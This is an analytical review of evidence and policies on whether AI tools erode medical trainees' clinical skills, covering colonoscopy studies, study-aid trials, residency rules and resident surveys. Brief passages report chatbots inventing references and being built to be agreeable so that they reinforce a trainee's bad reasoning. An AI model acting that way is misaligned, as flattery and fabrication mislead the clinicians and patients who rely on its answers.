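The gastroenterologist Tyler Berzin and the cardiologist Eric Topol distinguished three ways AI could damage doctors' skills, in a 2025 *Lancet* article excerpted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025).

- **Deskilling** is losing a skill one had, through relying on a tool. An experienced radiologist might get worse at finding cancers without AI after years of using it.
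- **Never-skilling** is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. A resident might finish training without ever having learned to build a list of diagnoses alone.
- **Mis-skilling** is learning a tool's errors as if they were correct practice. A student might learn from a chatbot that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it is not.

Writers do not always distinguish between these three terms. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, which summarises a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, applies all of them to learners. Trainees can lose only skills they have already learned, such as those a resident learned in medical school.

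Researchers can detect deskilling by testing the same doctors without AI before and after they start using it. To detect never-skilling, they need a comparison group of similar trainees who learned without AI, because a trainee who learns slowly with AI may still improve over the year.

Mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career. The risk for students depends partly on the quality of the material they learn from. Sánchez describes a test in which clinical experts assessed illness scripts GPT-4 wrote for 184 diseases. They considered 56% sufficient for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. Newer models would probably do better, but students would struggle to spot the bad scripts that remain.

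A warning may reduce this risk. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played the part of clinicians and classified tissue samples as showing or not showing an invented disease. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes made them less likely to take on its bias. But the samples were simple patterns of coloured cells, which are far easier to judge than a page of medical argument.

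### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling is the colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

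Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

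Other results make that explanation less certain. In the months after the software was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it before. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors who had already become worse through using it. But the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

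The patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. That is possible, but doctors who had stopped screening may not have been busier overall.

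The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the colonoscope, which would have helped to show whether they had become hasty.

Even if AI caused the whole fall, the study would be weak evidence about trainees. Its 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years' experience. They already knew what an adenoma looked like, so a decline over three months could reflect a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge. Trainees are still learning to recognise adenomas, and software that points them out might hinder or speed up that learning. Finding polyps on a screen is also very different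 from reasoning through a case with a chatbot.

### Learning colonoscopy with AI

Two other studies did include less experienced doctors, and neither found that AI harmed their skills. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies. They worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven of the doctors were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

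| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The percentages show how often doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Inexperienced doctors found more with the software. After they stopped using it, their rate was no longer clearly different from the original once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any stage, which is some evidence against the Polish result. But the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps smaller than five millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding them.

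The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. The final phase came on average about 17 months after the first, and doctors early in their careers might be expected to improve in that time. If they would have improved without AI, finding no change could mean that the software held them back. Pedersen and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no group that worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

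*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing never-skilling because it had a comparison group. Three new endoscopists in Poland trained with detection software and three without it, each doing at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training.

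The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, which is the opposite of what never-skilling would produce. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%), which are flatter and harder to see. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned from frequent alerts during training to inspect the bowel more thoroughly.

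The comparison is weak because its effective sample is six doctors, not 6,000 patients. Their assignment to the two kinds of training was not random, and colonoscopists differ a lot in how many adenomas they find, so one especially careful doctor among the three who trained with AI could account for much of the gap. Still, the result fits the theory of how skill forms. The trainees still had to search for polyps themselves, and each mark the software made gave them immediate feedback on what a polyp looks like. A chatbot that writes out a diagnosis leaves much less of the work to the trainee.

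### Studying with generative AI

Experiments with generative AI in medical education have mostly tested it as a study aid, not as a source of diagnoses for real patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention* distinguishes between using AI for explanations and quizzes, using it as a tutor that adapts to the student, and using it without restrictions, where students mainly look for answers. These uses demand different amounts of effort. A person interviewed by the medical publisher JMIR reports seeing skills decline when AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" when AI requires it.

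A small trial of a chatbot built around a medical school's own course is consistent with this. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports that 44 second-year students produced better notes and did better in group discussions when they had prepared with the chatbot, but did not remember significantly more in a later test. Of the 26 students who left comments, 16 said that preparing with the chatbot took longer, so the extra time may explain some of the improvement.

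Other students saved time and learned about as much. *Enhancing ophthalmology students' awareness of retinitis pigmentosa* describes 142 medical students who studied a rare inherited eye disease with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT reviewed the material for 24 minutes on average, compared with 43 minutes for the others. They scored 115 out of 135 on a test, against 111, a difference that could be due to chance. Because students took the test soon after studying, it can't show whether putting in less effort disadvantages them later.

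These studies are short, and some were not designed to measure lasting learning. *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students* (Kalam, Masoud and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports a two-week randomised trial of short-term academic performance. Knowing facts about a disease is also only part of diagnosing it. A student could score well on a test about retinitis pigmentosa and still not think of it when a patient complains of poor night vision.

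No published study appears to have followed residents who used generative AI over months or years and then tested how well they diagnosed without it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* likewise found that the studies it reviewed had not systematically evaluated deskilling over time. Researchers could fill the gap by randomly assigning residency programmes to allow or postpone chatbots for a year, then giving all the residents the same unaided test. But they might struggle to keep the comparison group from using AI. Sketchy cites a 2026 study by Tan and colleagues in which every medical, nursing and emergency medicine student surveyed already used chatbots.

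## What programmes forbid, permit and postpone

Medical schools and residency programmes have had to write rules on generative AI without long-term evidence of how it affects trainees' skills, and their rules differ. A department in Toronto forbids residents to use AI for diagnosis or treatment plans at any stage of training. A university in Oregon lets its residents use approved tools if they disclose it. Other institutions leave the decision to individual programmes or set out only general principles.

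### Binding policies and guidance

The University of Toronto's Department of Family and Community Medicine (DFCM) has the strictest rules. Its March 2026 policy sets out what residents "must not" do, but lists no penalties.

Two American institutions can discipline trainees who break their rules on AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Graduate Medical Education*, from Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), took effect on 12 February 2026. Graduate medical education (GME) is the American term for residency and fellowship training. Central Iowa Health Corporation's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence in GME* dates from June 2025 and covers residency programmes in the UnityPoint hospital network.

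*Usage Policy for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)-Powered Tools*, by Skehan, Chang and Deb, contains similar rules for medical students at UMass Chan Medical School in Massachusetts, with academic penalties for breaking them. Its approval and effective dates are blank, so it appears to be a draft.

The other documents are guidance or advice. The University of British Columbia's *Generative AI in Clinical Reasoning & Documentation* is a one-page guide for medical students. *Residents and Fellows* comes from Western Michigan University's medical school (WMed), and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in GP Training and Workplace Based Assessment* comes from the UK's Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP). *Position Statement and Guiding Principles for the Responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, covers the university's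 residents in every specialty.

Guidance can still contain firm rules. The British Columbia guide has a list headed "Do not", and Queen's requires residents to use only approved platforms. The table is ordered roughly from the strictest rules on diagnosis to the most permissive.

| Institution | Trainees covered | AI for diagnosis and treatment plans | AI for clinical notes | AI for study | Main conditions |
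|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFCM | Family medicine residents | No | No, except AI scribes in the last six months | Only vetted, evidence-based platforms | Residents verify the output |
| University of British Columbia | Medical students | AI may not generate them independently | No, except scribes in year 4 with approval | Yes, without real patient cases | The student leads and verifies |
| Skehan and colleagues, for UMass Chan | Medical students | AI may not generate them from scratch | Scribes only with the course director's permission | Yes, with disclosure | A supervisor reviews any conclusion that AI influenced |
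| Central Iowa Health Corporation | Residents and medical students | Each programme decides | Each programme decides | Each programme decides | Approved tools only |
| OHSU | Residents and fellows | Yes, unless the programme withholds the tool | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, where the programme permits it | Approved tools for patient care, and disclosure |
| WMed | Residents and fellows | Yes, as support under supervision | Yes, with disclosure | Yes | Some tools may require proof of competence |
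| Queen's University | Residents | Yes, as support under supervision | Yes | Programmes give guidance | Approved platforms, and patients should know |
| RCGP | GP registrars (residents in general practice) | No specific rule | Outside the guidance | Yes | Registrars check the output but need not declare it |

None of these institutions has a separate rule for treatment plans, although a bad plan is often harder to catch than a bad diagnosis.

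### Toronto's ban

DFCM forbids residents from using AI to generate histories, physical examinations, clinic notes, differentials (lists of possible diagnoses), assessments or management plans. The stated purpose is for residents to learn to do these things independently. The ban covers community clinics as well as teaching hospitals. It applies only to residents, so a supervising doctor in the same clinic may be using the forbidden tools.

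Residents may use AI for their own study if the platform is vetted and evidence-based and they check its output. DFCM's example is OpenEvidence, a generative AI tool that answers clinicians' questions with text drawn from the medical literature. Toronto has therefore banned only one use of generative AI, and the boundary of that use is hard to locate. For example, a resident who has just examined a woman with drooping eyelids might ask OpenEvidence what causes them. The resident could call this self-directed learning, but the answer is also a differential diagnosis for that patient. DFCM does not explain how its rules apply to such a case.

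An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Residents may use one only in the last six months of training, which in Canadian family medicine usually lasts two years. They must first show that they are competent in documentation, synthesis and reasoning, and get approval from two directors. A supervisor must oversee the use. The clinic must already use the scribe routinely and have the money for it, so access depends partly on where a resident works.

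After these conditions, DFCM refers readers back to the general ban. This suggests that the scribe may write up what the doctor and patient discussed, but the resident must still supply the assessment and plan. Many scribes also draft those sections, so the resident would have to delete them or switch that feature off.

Only DFCM's rule on scribes has phases, although DFCM describes its approach as phased. The ban on AI for diagnosis lasts until the end of residency, so a doctor who obeyed it would not be free to ask a chatbot for a diagnosis until after graduating, when no supervisor is there to notice a bad answer. DFCM says that the University of British Columbia, the University of Alberta, Laval, McGill and McMaster also have cautious, phased policies for residents, but it does not say what each one forbids.

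### Who reasons first

Students in British Columbia may not use AI to "independently generate" differentials, investigations or treatment plans. Skehan and colleagues would bar students at UMass Chan from using it to generate differentials or management plans "de novo" (from scratch). Both qualifications seem to allow a student who has already worked out an answer to compare it with the AI's.

British Columbia's guide is inconsistent about whether students may use AI for real patients. It includes a short clinical reasoning routine, DEFT-AI, which begins with the question of what the student's differential diagnosis was before using AI. This implies that students may sometimes consult AI about a patient. But the guide also limits AI to "high-level study support only (no real patient cases)". A careful student could conclude either that AI is allowed as a second opinion or that it should not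 be used on the ward at all.

Skehan and colleagues are clearer about the rules for students. Students could put clinical questions to OpenEvidence or UpToDate as long as they cited it. If the output influenced their clinical judgement, they would have to go over their conclusions with the supervising clinician before acting. They could also use unavoidable AI features built into the hospital's systems, such as automatic summaries of a patient's chart. A student might therefore read an AI's account of the patient before forming any view, without having chosen to use AI.

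The order matters for learning, but it is almost impossible to enforce, because a supervisor who hears only the finished list cannot tell whether the student or the chatbot produced it.

Both schools are stricter about clinical notes than about studying. British Columbia's students may not use AI even to edit or summarise a note. They may not use ambient scribes independently in the first three years, and in the fourth they need explicit approval and the patient's consent. For written assignments, Skehan and colleagues would let students use AI for outlines, grammar and clarity if they disclose it. Skehan and colleagues disclosed their own use of ChatGPT 5.2 to make the policy's wording clearer.

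### Approved tools

In Oregon and Iowa, residents may use only the AI tools that their institution has approved, although OHSU applies this strictly only to patient care and confidential data. Approval can protect patients' privacy and keep out products that nobody has examined. But an approved tool can still give a wrong answer about a particular patient, and a resident who acts on that answer makes a commission error even while following the rules on approved software.

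OHSU relies on disclosure to deal with that problem. Trainees must tell their team and supervisors when AI has contributed to their work, and the policy gives an example: "the differential I am presenting was generated by AI". Toronto's rules forbid residents from using AI to generate a differential. OHSU also expects doctors to check AI-assisted work against "validated academic sources", and makes supervisors share responsibility for its accuracy.

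A resident who discloses using AI gives the supervisor a reason to examine the resident's reasoning more closely, while one who secretly breaks a ban does not. But disclosure requirements work only if residents are honest, and a resident who must report every use of AI may prefer to say nothing. None of the eight documents describes a way to detect concealed use.

Central Iowa Health Corporation calls the use of AI in medicine and medical education a "foregone conclusion", but lets each programme director decide if, when and how trainees use language models and AI scribes. One programme could forbid them while another in the same hospital encourages them. Each programme must report once a year on how trainees use AI and what effect it has had. Careful reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how AI affects trainees' learning.

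The Iowa policy exempts the clinical references UpToDate and DynaMed because doctors already use them widely. Such references have become harder to distinguish from generative AI. Skehan and colleagues list UpToDate Expert AI as a generative tool, alongside ChatGPT. A policy that exempts a reference work by name may also exempt a chatbot that its publisher later adds.

Rules can also change when a resident changes hospital. OHSU's trainees follow the host institution's rules when they work elsewhere, and Skehan and colleagues propose holding students to the policy of the clinical system where they are working. A resident might therefore face discipline for using a tool that was allowed the month before.

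### Postponing use until a trainee is ready

Some institutions postpone trainees' use of AI instead of banning it. OHSU lets programmes restrict or prohibit even approved tools until a trainee reaches educational milestones set in advance by the programme. OHSU does not prescribe the milestones, so a programme could require a year of satisfactory supervision, a test of unaided diagnosis or something much less demanding.

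In *Ambient AI in Residency Training*, Rehman (2026) proposes a similar sequence for clinical notes. Residents would first show that they can document a case well, then use AI under supervision, and finally use it routinely. Toronto's conditions for scribes follow much the same logic.

WMed may require residents to show that they understand a tool's capabilities, limits and biases before they use it without close supervision. This tests knowledge of AI, whereas Rehman would test whether residents can do the work without it. A resident could pass either test and fail the other. For example, someone who knows how language models fabricate facts may still be unable to build a differential diagnosis.

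A test of unaided ability protects better against never-skilling than against deskilling, which can begin after the resident passes. To guard against both, a programme would have to retest unaided performance later, and none of the eight documents requires this for diagnosis.

Individual milestones are fairer than a fixed date because residents learn at different speeds. They also take more work, since someone has to design the test and judge each resident. Toronto combines the two for scribes, requiring residents to have demonstrated competence and to be in their last six months of training.

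### Principles without a ban

Queen's University, also in Ontario, is much more permissive than Toronto. Its residents may use AI to support clinical judgement but remain accountable for their decisions. They must use approved platforms and learn to oversee the software, and supervisors should make sure AI does not bypass critical safety checks. Patients should know when AI contributes to their care.

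Toronto and Queen's both cite the province's medical regulator and the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which advises doctors on legal risk. Queen's does not forbid AI-generated differentials, so Toronto's ban looks more like a decision about education than a requirement of the regulator. The two may differ less in practice, because individual programmes at Queen's can give their own guidance on educational uses of AI.

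WMed is similarly permissive. Residents may use AI to work through clinical reasoning exercises, find information at the point of care and summarise clinical information for review. They should use it under a supervising doctor's guidance when it contributes to a decision about a patient.

In Britain, the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) advises educators to expect registrars to use generative AI in workplace-based assessment, in which supervisors judge trainees on their everyday work. Registrars can ask it to gather and summarise information, identify gaps in their knowledge or suggest questions for reflecting on a case. They do not have to declare this in their training portfolio. The RCGP warns that over-reliance could stop them learning to interpret clinical data, and that a model's references may be made up. It recommends prompts that ask the AI to check its own output,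 but makes the registrar responsible for verifying the result.

The RCGP is last in the table because it is so relaxed about study and disclosure, but it has not given registrars general permission to diagnose with a chatbot. Its guidance does not cover transcribing notes, summarising records or writing referral letters, on the grounds that these raise the same questions for qualified GPs. Registrars must still follow their employer's rules on approved tools and patient data.

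None of the eight institutions explicitly tells trainees to use clinical practice guidelines (published recommendations that expert groups base on systematic reviews) instead of AI. OHSU comes closest, but its instruction to cross-check against academic sources applies after the AI has answered. Toronto directs residents who want to study with AI to another AI tool.

### How common the rules are

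In a 2024 survey by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), 69% of medical schools reported formal AI policies or guidelines for education and 51% reported them for clinical work, according to the AAMC's *Generative AI in Academic Medicine* (2025). These figures include both strict and permissive policies, so they do not show how many schools restrict AI for diagnosis. They also cover only medical schools, and a residency programme may have different rules from the school it is attached to.

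The Alliance for Academic Internal Medicine's *2025 APDIM Annual Survey of Internal Medicine Residency Program Directors* (2026), the best recent survey of American residency directors, covers teaching about AI rather than rules on its use. Between August and December 2025, 240 directors answered its question on AI. About 32% already offered formal instruction on the appropriate use of AI, and another 47% planned to start in the next academic year. About 18% had no such plans, and the rest were unsure. A single noon lecture counted as formal instruction, so the 32% may include programmes that teach very little.

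A director who offers such a lecture might forbid AI for diagnosis, encourage it or have no policy. APDIM, the association of internal medicine programme directors, planned a full section on AI in residency education for its 2026 survey.

Trainees may not know about a policy even where one exists. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* reports a survey in which 92% of respondents were unaware or unsure of their medical school's AI policy, and 94% were unaware or unsure of the policy where they practised. Only 49 of 347 eligible trainees replied, and 13 of the 49 were residents, so the true proportions could be quite different. Some respondents may also have had no policy to know about. Still, a programme that restricts AI should probably check whether its residents know about the restrictions.

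### How much trainees use AI anyway

Surveys of residents report very different rates of language model use, partly because use has grown fast and partly because their questions differ. Fried, Dorn and colleagues (2024) surveyed 152 residents in North Carolina for *Large language models in internal medicine residency*. About 26% used language models, and none had received formal training in them.

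*The Unsupervised Curriculum* reports that 96% of the internal medicine residents surveyed at Griffin Hospital, a community hospital in Connecticut, used AI in clinical work, but only 18% had received structured training. Their most common uses included summarising research, reducing paperwork and expanding a differential, which is the use that Toronto forbids most clearly. Residents at one hospital may not be typical.

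The largest survey of residents, *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* (Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), found less reliance on AI for diagnosis. It analysed answers that 2,850 Japanese residents gave in January 2025. About 39% used generative AI as a search engine in clinical work, but only 13% of those users relied on it as their main resource for differential diagnoses, while more than half relied mainly on textbooks.

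The 39% is probably too low. Miwa and colleagues asked residents to rate their use on a five-point scale and counted those who chose the midpoint as non-users. As a result, the non-users included 44 residents who named AI-generated articles or summaries as their main resource for differential diagnosis. The survey is also nearly two years old, and only about a third of the invited residents completed it.

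Not all the answers suggest that users were careless. Residents who used AI were more likely to know about automation bias (68% against 52%) and to report examining patients thoroughly. These are self-reports, and keen residents may both try new tools and examine patients carefully, so AI need not have caused the difference. Users were also more likely to rely on self-study instead of asking the attending (68% against 58%). If chatbots are replacing some of those conversations, supervisors may have fewer chances to notice errors, but the survey can't show whether this is happening.

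Residents under a ban will often work alongside doctors who use AI every day. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an October 2026 study of about 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about subjects outside their own specialty, where mistakes would presumably be harder to spot.

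Under Toronto's exemption, DFCM names OpenEvidence as a platform suitable for study, but practising clinicians use it mostly to decide what to do for patients. Residents may be more disciplined, but DFCM is asking them to use the tool differently from most of its users.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that more than 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, about double the share in 2023. Much of this use was for documentation and summarising, so the figure does not show how many use AI to diagnose. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Most physicians (88%) were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and the concern was greater among doctors early in their careers.

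Garvey (2025), writing for the same association in *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, argues that AI is now so common that the debate over whether residents should use it has effectively ended, and that programmes should decide how to teach them to use it well. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum* offers a framework for doing so, which sets out the skills learners need at each stage of medical education.

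Widespread use of AI does not determine whether restricting it is wise. Medical schools keep phones out of examinations, although every student owns one, because they want to know what students can do alone. But a restriction is harder to enforce on a resident working a night shift, usually without anyone acting as invigilator. Programmes can also teach residents about AI while restricting its use. OHSU expects trainees to develop their skills both with and without AI, and a programme could teach residents how models fail while forbidding them to use one for diagnosis.

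## The reasons educators give, and how well they hold

Educators who want to restrict AI give six main reasons. They argue that trainees must first learn to reason unaided, that trainees can't yet spot a wrong answer, and that models invent facts. They also argue that supervisors can no longer tell what a trainee knows, that the doctor stays legally responsible, and that patient data may leak.

Several of these reasons appear in an editorial in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* by Fares Alahdab and others at the University of Missouri. BMJ Group's press release, *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*, lists the six risks they identify: automation bias, outsourced reasoning, deskilling, biased data, fabricated information and breaches of privacy. The editorial passed external peer review, but the release labels it as opinion.

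The Missouri group does not call for a ban. It wants teachers to grade how students reach an answer as well as the answer, hold some assessments without AI, and test whether students can use AI competently. According to ACDIS's *AI overuse undermines young doctors’ critical thinking, study finds*, the group also thinks policies should define acceptable uses separately for studying, assignments and clinical documentation.

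### Learning to reason unaided

The most important educational reason for restriction is the fear of never-skilling, which Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter discussed in *JAMA* on 14 October 2026. Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes their central question as how young doctors will develop independent judgement when they can look up ready-made answers. According to the site's AI-generated summary, they recommend training both with and without AI.

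Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in an AAMC interview, *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, that trainees should learn to write a note before they get a scribe, and to form a differential diagnosis before an AI shows them one. He thinks professionals need to be reasonably good at a task on their own before they can do it well with AI. He would drop some traditional learning, such as memorising the chemical reactions of the Krebs cycle, but would keep diagnostic reasoning, "at least for now".

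In the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Cottingham (2026) reports three ways researchers think never-skilling could happen. A student may never practise reasoning because the AI supplies the answers. They may also fail to learn when to trust the AI and when to check it, or may stop noticing their own uncertainty. A ban would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because residents can't learn when to trust a tool they never use.

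The argument fits what psychologists know about learning, but nobody has shown that chatbots cause never-skilling in doctors. Developments Today reports that a paper on the subject in *Nature Medicine* relies on learning theory and early warning signs, and does not claim direct evidence from medical education. The small Polish study of new endoscopists suggested the opposite, though it tested polyp-detection software, not chatbots.

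Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, doubts that losing an older skill must be harmful. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), he draws a comparison with laparoscopic surgery, in which surgeons operate through small cuts using a camera. Chehade used to worry that surgeons trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery.

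Unaided diagnosis could become less necessary, as open surgery did. But the newer surgical methods can handle many complications, not all, and a surgeon who meets one of the others still needs to be able to operate open or have a colleague who can. Surgeons could also rely less on open surgery only once the newer methods had improved, while today's residents will soon be practising with models that still make mistakes. And a laparoscopic surgeon can see on the screen whether the bleeding has stopped, but a resident who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not find out for days.

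Wachter agrees that losing a skill is sometimes fine. In the AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, he says he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. He still wants doctors to keep up their skills because AI tools are not always available, and he points out that airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months.

Rachael Bedard, a doctor who teaches students and residents, distinguishes between doctors who already have clinical judgement and those still developing it. In *AI made me a better doctor* (2026), an essay that The Straits Times republished from the *New York Times*, Bedard writes that she is confident she knows what doctors do, but less confident about keeping up with changing facts. Such a doctor can get facts from a chatbot and supply the judgement, but a student who has not yet developed that judgement may take both from the chatbot.

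Bedard's essay is a personal impression, and the evidence on who benefits most is mixed. The AAMC describes a Danish study in which AI helped experienced endoscopists find more tumours but did not significantly help inexperienced ones. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found the opposite. In several tests of diagnosis and treatment, weaker performers gained the most. But these studies measured how well people did while using AI, and a trainee could give better answers with AI while learning less.

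Even if Bedard and Wachter are right, their argument supports delaying AI more than banning it throughout residency. Wachter would first find out what trainees can do alone, then gradually let them use AI as a "copilot". He would also like software that makes trainees give their own answer before it comments. That would be easier to enforce than an instruction to think first.

### The studies Toronto cites

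The University of Toronto's family medicine department bases its policy partly on three papers from 2025. It cites them for its claims that AI may weaken trainees' ability to synthesise information, impede their critical thinking, and affect their memory and accountability. None of the three appears to show that using AI for diagnosis harms medical trainees.

The first, Gilchrist and Goldszmidt's *Proceed with caution: Conceptualizing the risk of artificial intelligence scribes in medical education*, does concern medical education. As the title indicates, it is a conceptual paper about scribes, so it can explain how harm might happen but can't establish that it does. A scribe also does a different job from a chatbot that proposes a diagnosis.

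DFCM cites "Gerlich, J. (2025)" in the journal *Societies* for the claim about critical thinking. The closest match is *AI Tools in Society* (2025), by Michael Gerlich, who surveyed and interviewed 666 people of different ages and levels of education. Those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and a statistical analysis linked this to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid.

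The published questionnaire asked people how often they compared information from several sources and how confident they were about spotting fake news, but it did not test clinical reasoning. It measured offloading partly by asking how often they used Google and relied on phones to remember things. People who dislike careful checking may use AI more, so AI may not have caused their low scores. Gerlich acknowledges that the study relies on self-reports and says that experiments could provide causal evidence.

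DFCM's third citation is to "Olson, R., et al. (2025)" in *JAMA Network Open*. The closest match is *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025), by Kristine Olson, Meeker and colleagues, who surveyed 263 clinicians before and after they used an AI scribe for 30 days. Most of the clinicians were attending physicians, and they had practised for an average of 15 years.

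The share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from about 52% to 39%. The study had no comparison group, and only 60% of the clinicians who enrolled completed both surveys, so those who disliked the scribe may have dropped out. More importantly for Toronto, Olson and colleagues did not measure memory, the accuracy of notes or residents' accountability.

One of their results could still support DFCM's concern. Clinicians' average rating of how mentally demanding note-writing was fell from 6.8 to 4.4 on a ten-point scale. An experienced doctor may welcome that relief, but a resident may need the practice. Wachter told AAMC that typing a note sometimes made him realise he had forgotten to ask the patient something.

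The titles DFCM gives for the second and third papers also differ from the published ones. It lists Gerlich's paper as pages 412–425, but *Societies* has used article numbers instead since 2016, according to a notice attached to Gerlich's *Correction* (2025). These errors make it harder for residents to check the evidence behind the policy, though they do not make the policy wrong.

DFCM says only that AI "may" have these effects, which is fair. A department can protect trainees before harm is proven. But DFCM is making a judgement about how people learn, and these citations add little support for it.

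### Recognising a wrong answer

Trainees who don't know enough to judge an AI's answer can't reliably reject a bad one. The early radiology residents in Ankara, for example, made far more wrong decisions when the AI's risk estimates were wrong, while the advanced residents did hardly any worse. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education*, a systematic review, identified nine studies in which learners relied too heavily on generative AI. In one, participants became more confident even though working with the AI had failed. The nine studies don't show how often learners make this mistake, but they make it unlikely that the problem is limited to one experiment.

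A trainee who can't spot the AI's mistakes may not spot their own either, which weakens this argument. In the Swedish eardrum study, the simulated AI badly misled students on three of the 21 photographs. Their overall accuracy still rose from about 64% to 74%, so forbidding the tool would have caused more mistakes than it prevented.

Concerns about supervision could still favour a ban. A resident struggling with a case may hesitate or leave obvious gaps, which alerts the attending. With AI, the same resident can present a wrong answer fluently, with reasons the attending may find persuasive. This is plausible, but researchers have not compared how often attendings catch residents' own errors with how often they catch errors that come from AI.

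Telling trainees to be suspicious is a poor substitute for knowledge. *Human-GenAI collaboration in clinical reasoning education* reports that explicit warnings sometimes led students to undervalue good suggestions. Trainees judge suggestions better as they learn a particular field, so this reason also supports a restriction that ends when they can do the task well. A resident might be ready to use AI for chest infections long before rare nerve diseases.

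### Invented facts

A language model can cite a paper that does not exist or describe a patient as having a symptom nobody recorded. *Augmenting apprenticeship* (Tran, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper on training Australian GPs, warns that it is hard to see how a chatbot arrived at its answer. It also warns that chatbots are built to be agreeable and so may reinforce a trainee's bad reasoning. It advises trainees who use AI during a consultation to treat it as an aid to their own enquiry, not as a definitive source.

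Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are becoming more reliable. OpenEvidence, the tool DFCM names for residents' private study, scored 100% on the US medical licensing examination, according to the company. But AAMC cites a pilot study from December 2025 in which it correctly answered only about a third of questions about complex and subspecialty cases. Good examination scores are therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform on the cases where doctors most need help. The pilot study is a year old, so the current version may do better.

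The risk of false statements is a good reason to check AI answers, but a weak reason to forbid only residents from asking for them. An attending who asks about an unfamiliar disease gets the same false statements and may not recognise them either. People also get references wrong, as Toronto's policy shows. A rule based mainly on the risk of fabrication should change as models improve, but DFCM's ban on AI for diagnosis includes no accuracy test that would trigger a review.

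### What supervisors can tell

Attendings decide how much freedom to give a resident partly from how the resident presents cases. A clear account of the findings and a sensible differential used to be good evidence that the resident understood the patient, but a chatbot can now produce both. An attending who overestimates a resident may leave them alone with a patient they can't manage, so this affects patient safety as well as fair grading. Medical Brief reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* review also discusses the difficulty of supervising early learners who use AI.

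Supervisors never had very good evidence of students' skills. Wachter told AAMC that he usually has no time to watch a student interview a patient, so he judges that skill from the case presentation, which he calls an "imperfect proxy measure". A ban on AI restores the presentation's value as evidence only if students obey it. If they don't, an attending who trusts the ban may be easier to deceive than one who assumes that everybody uses AI.

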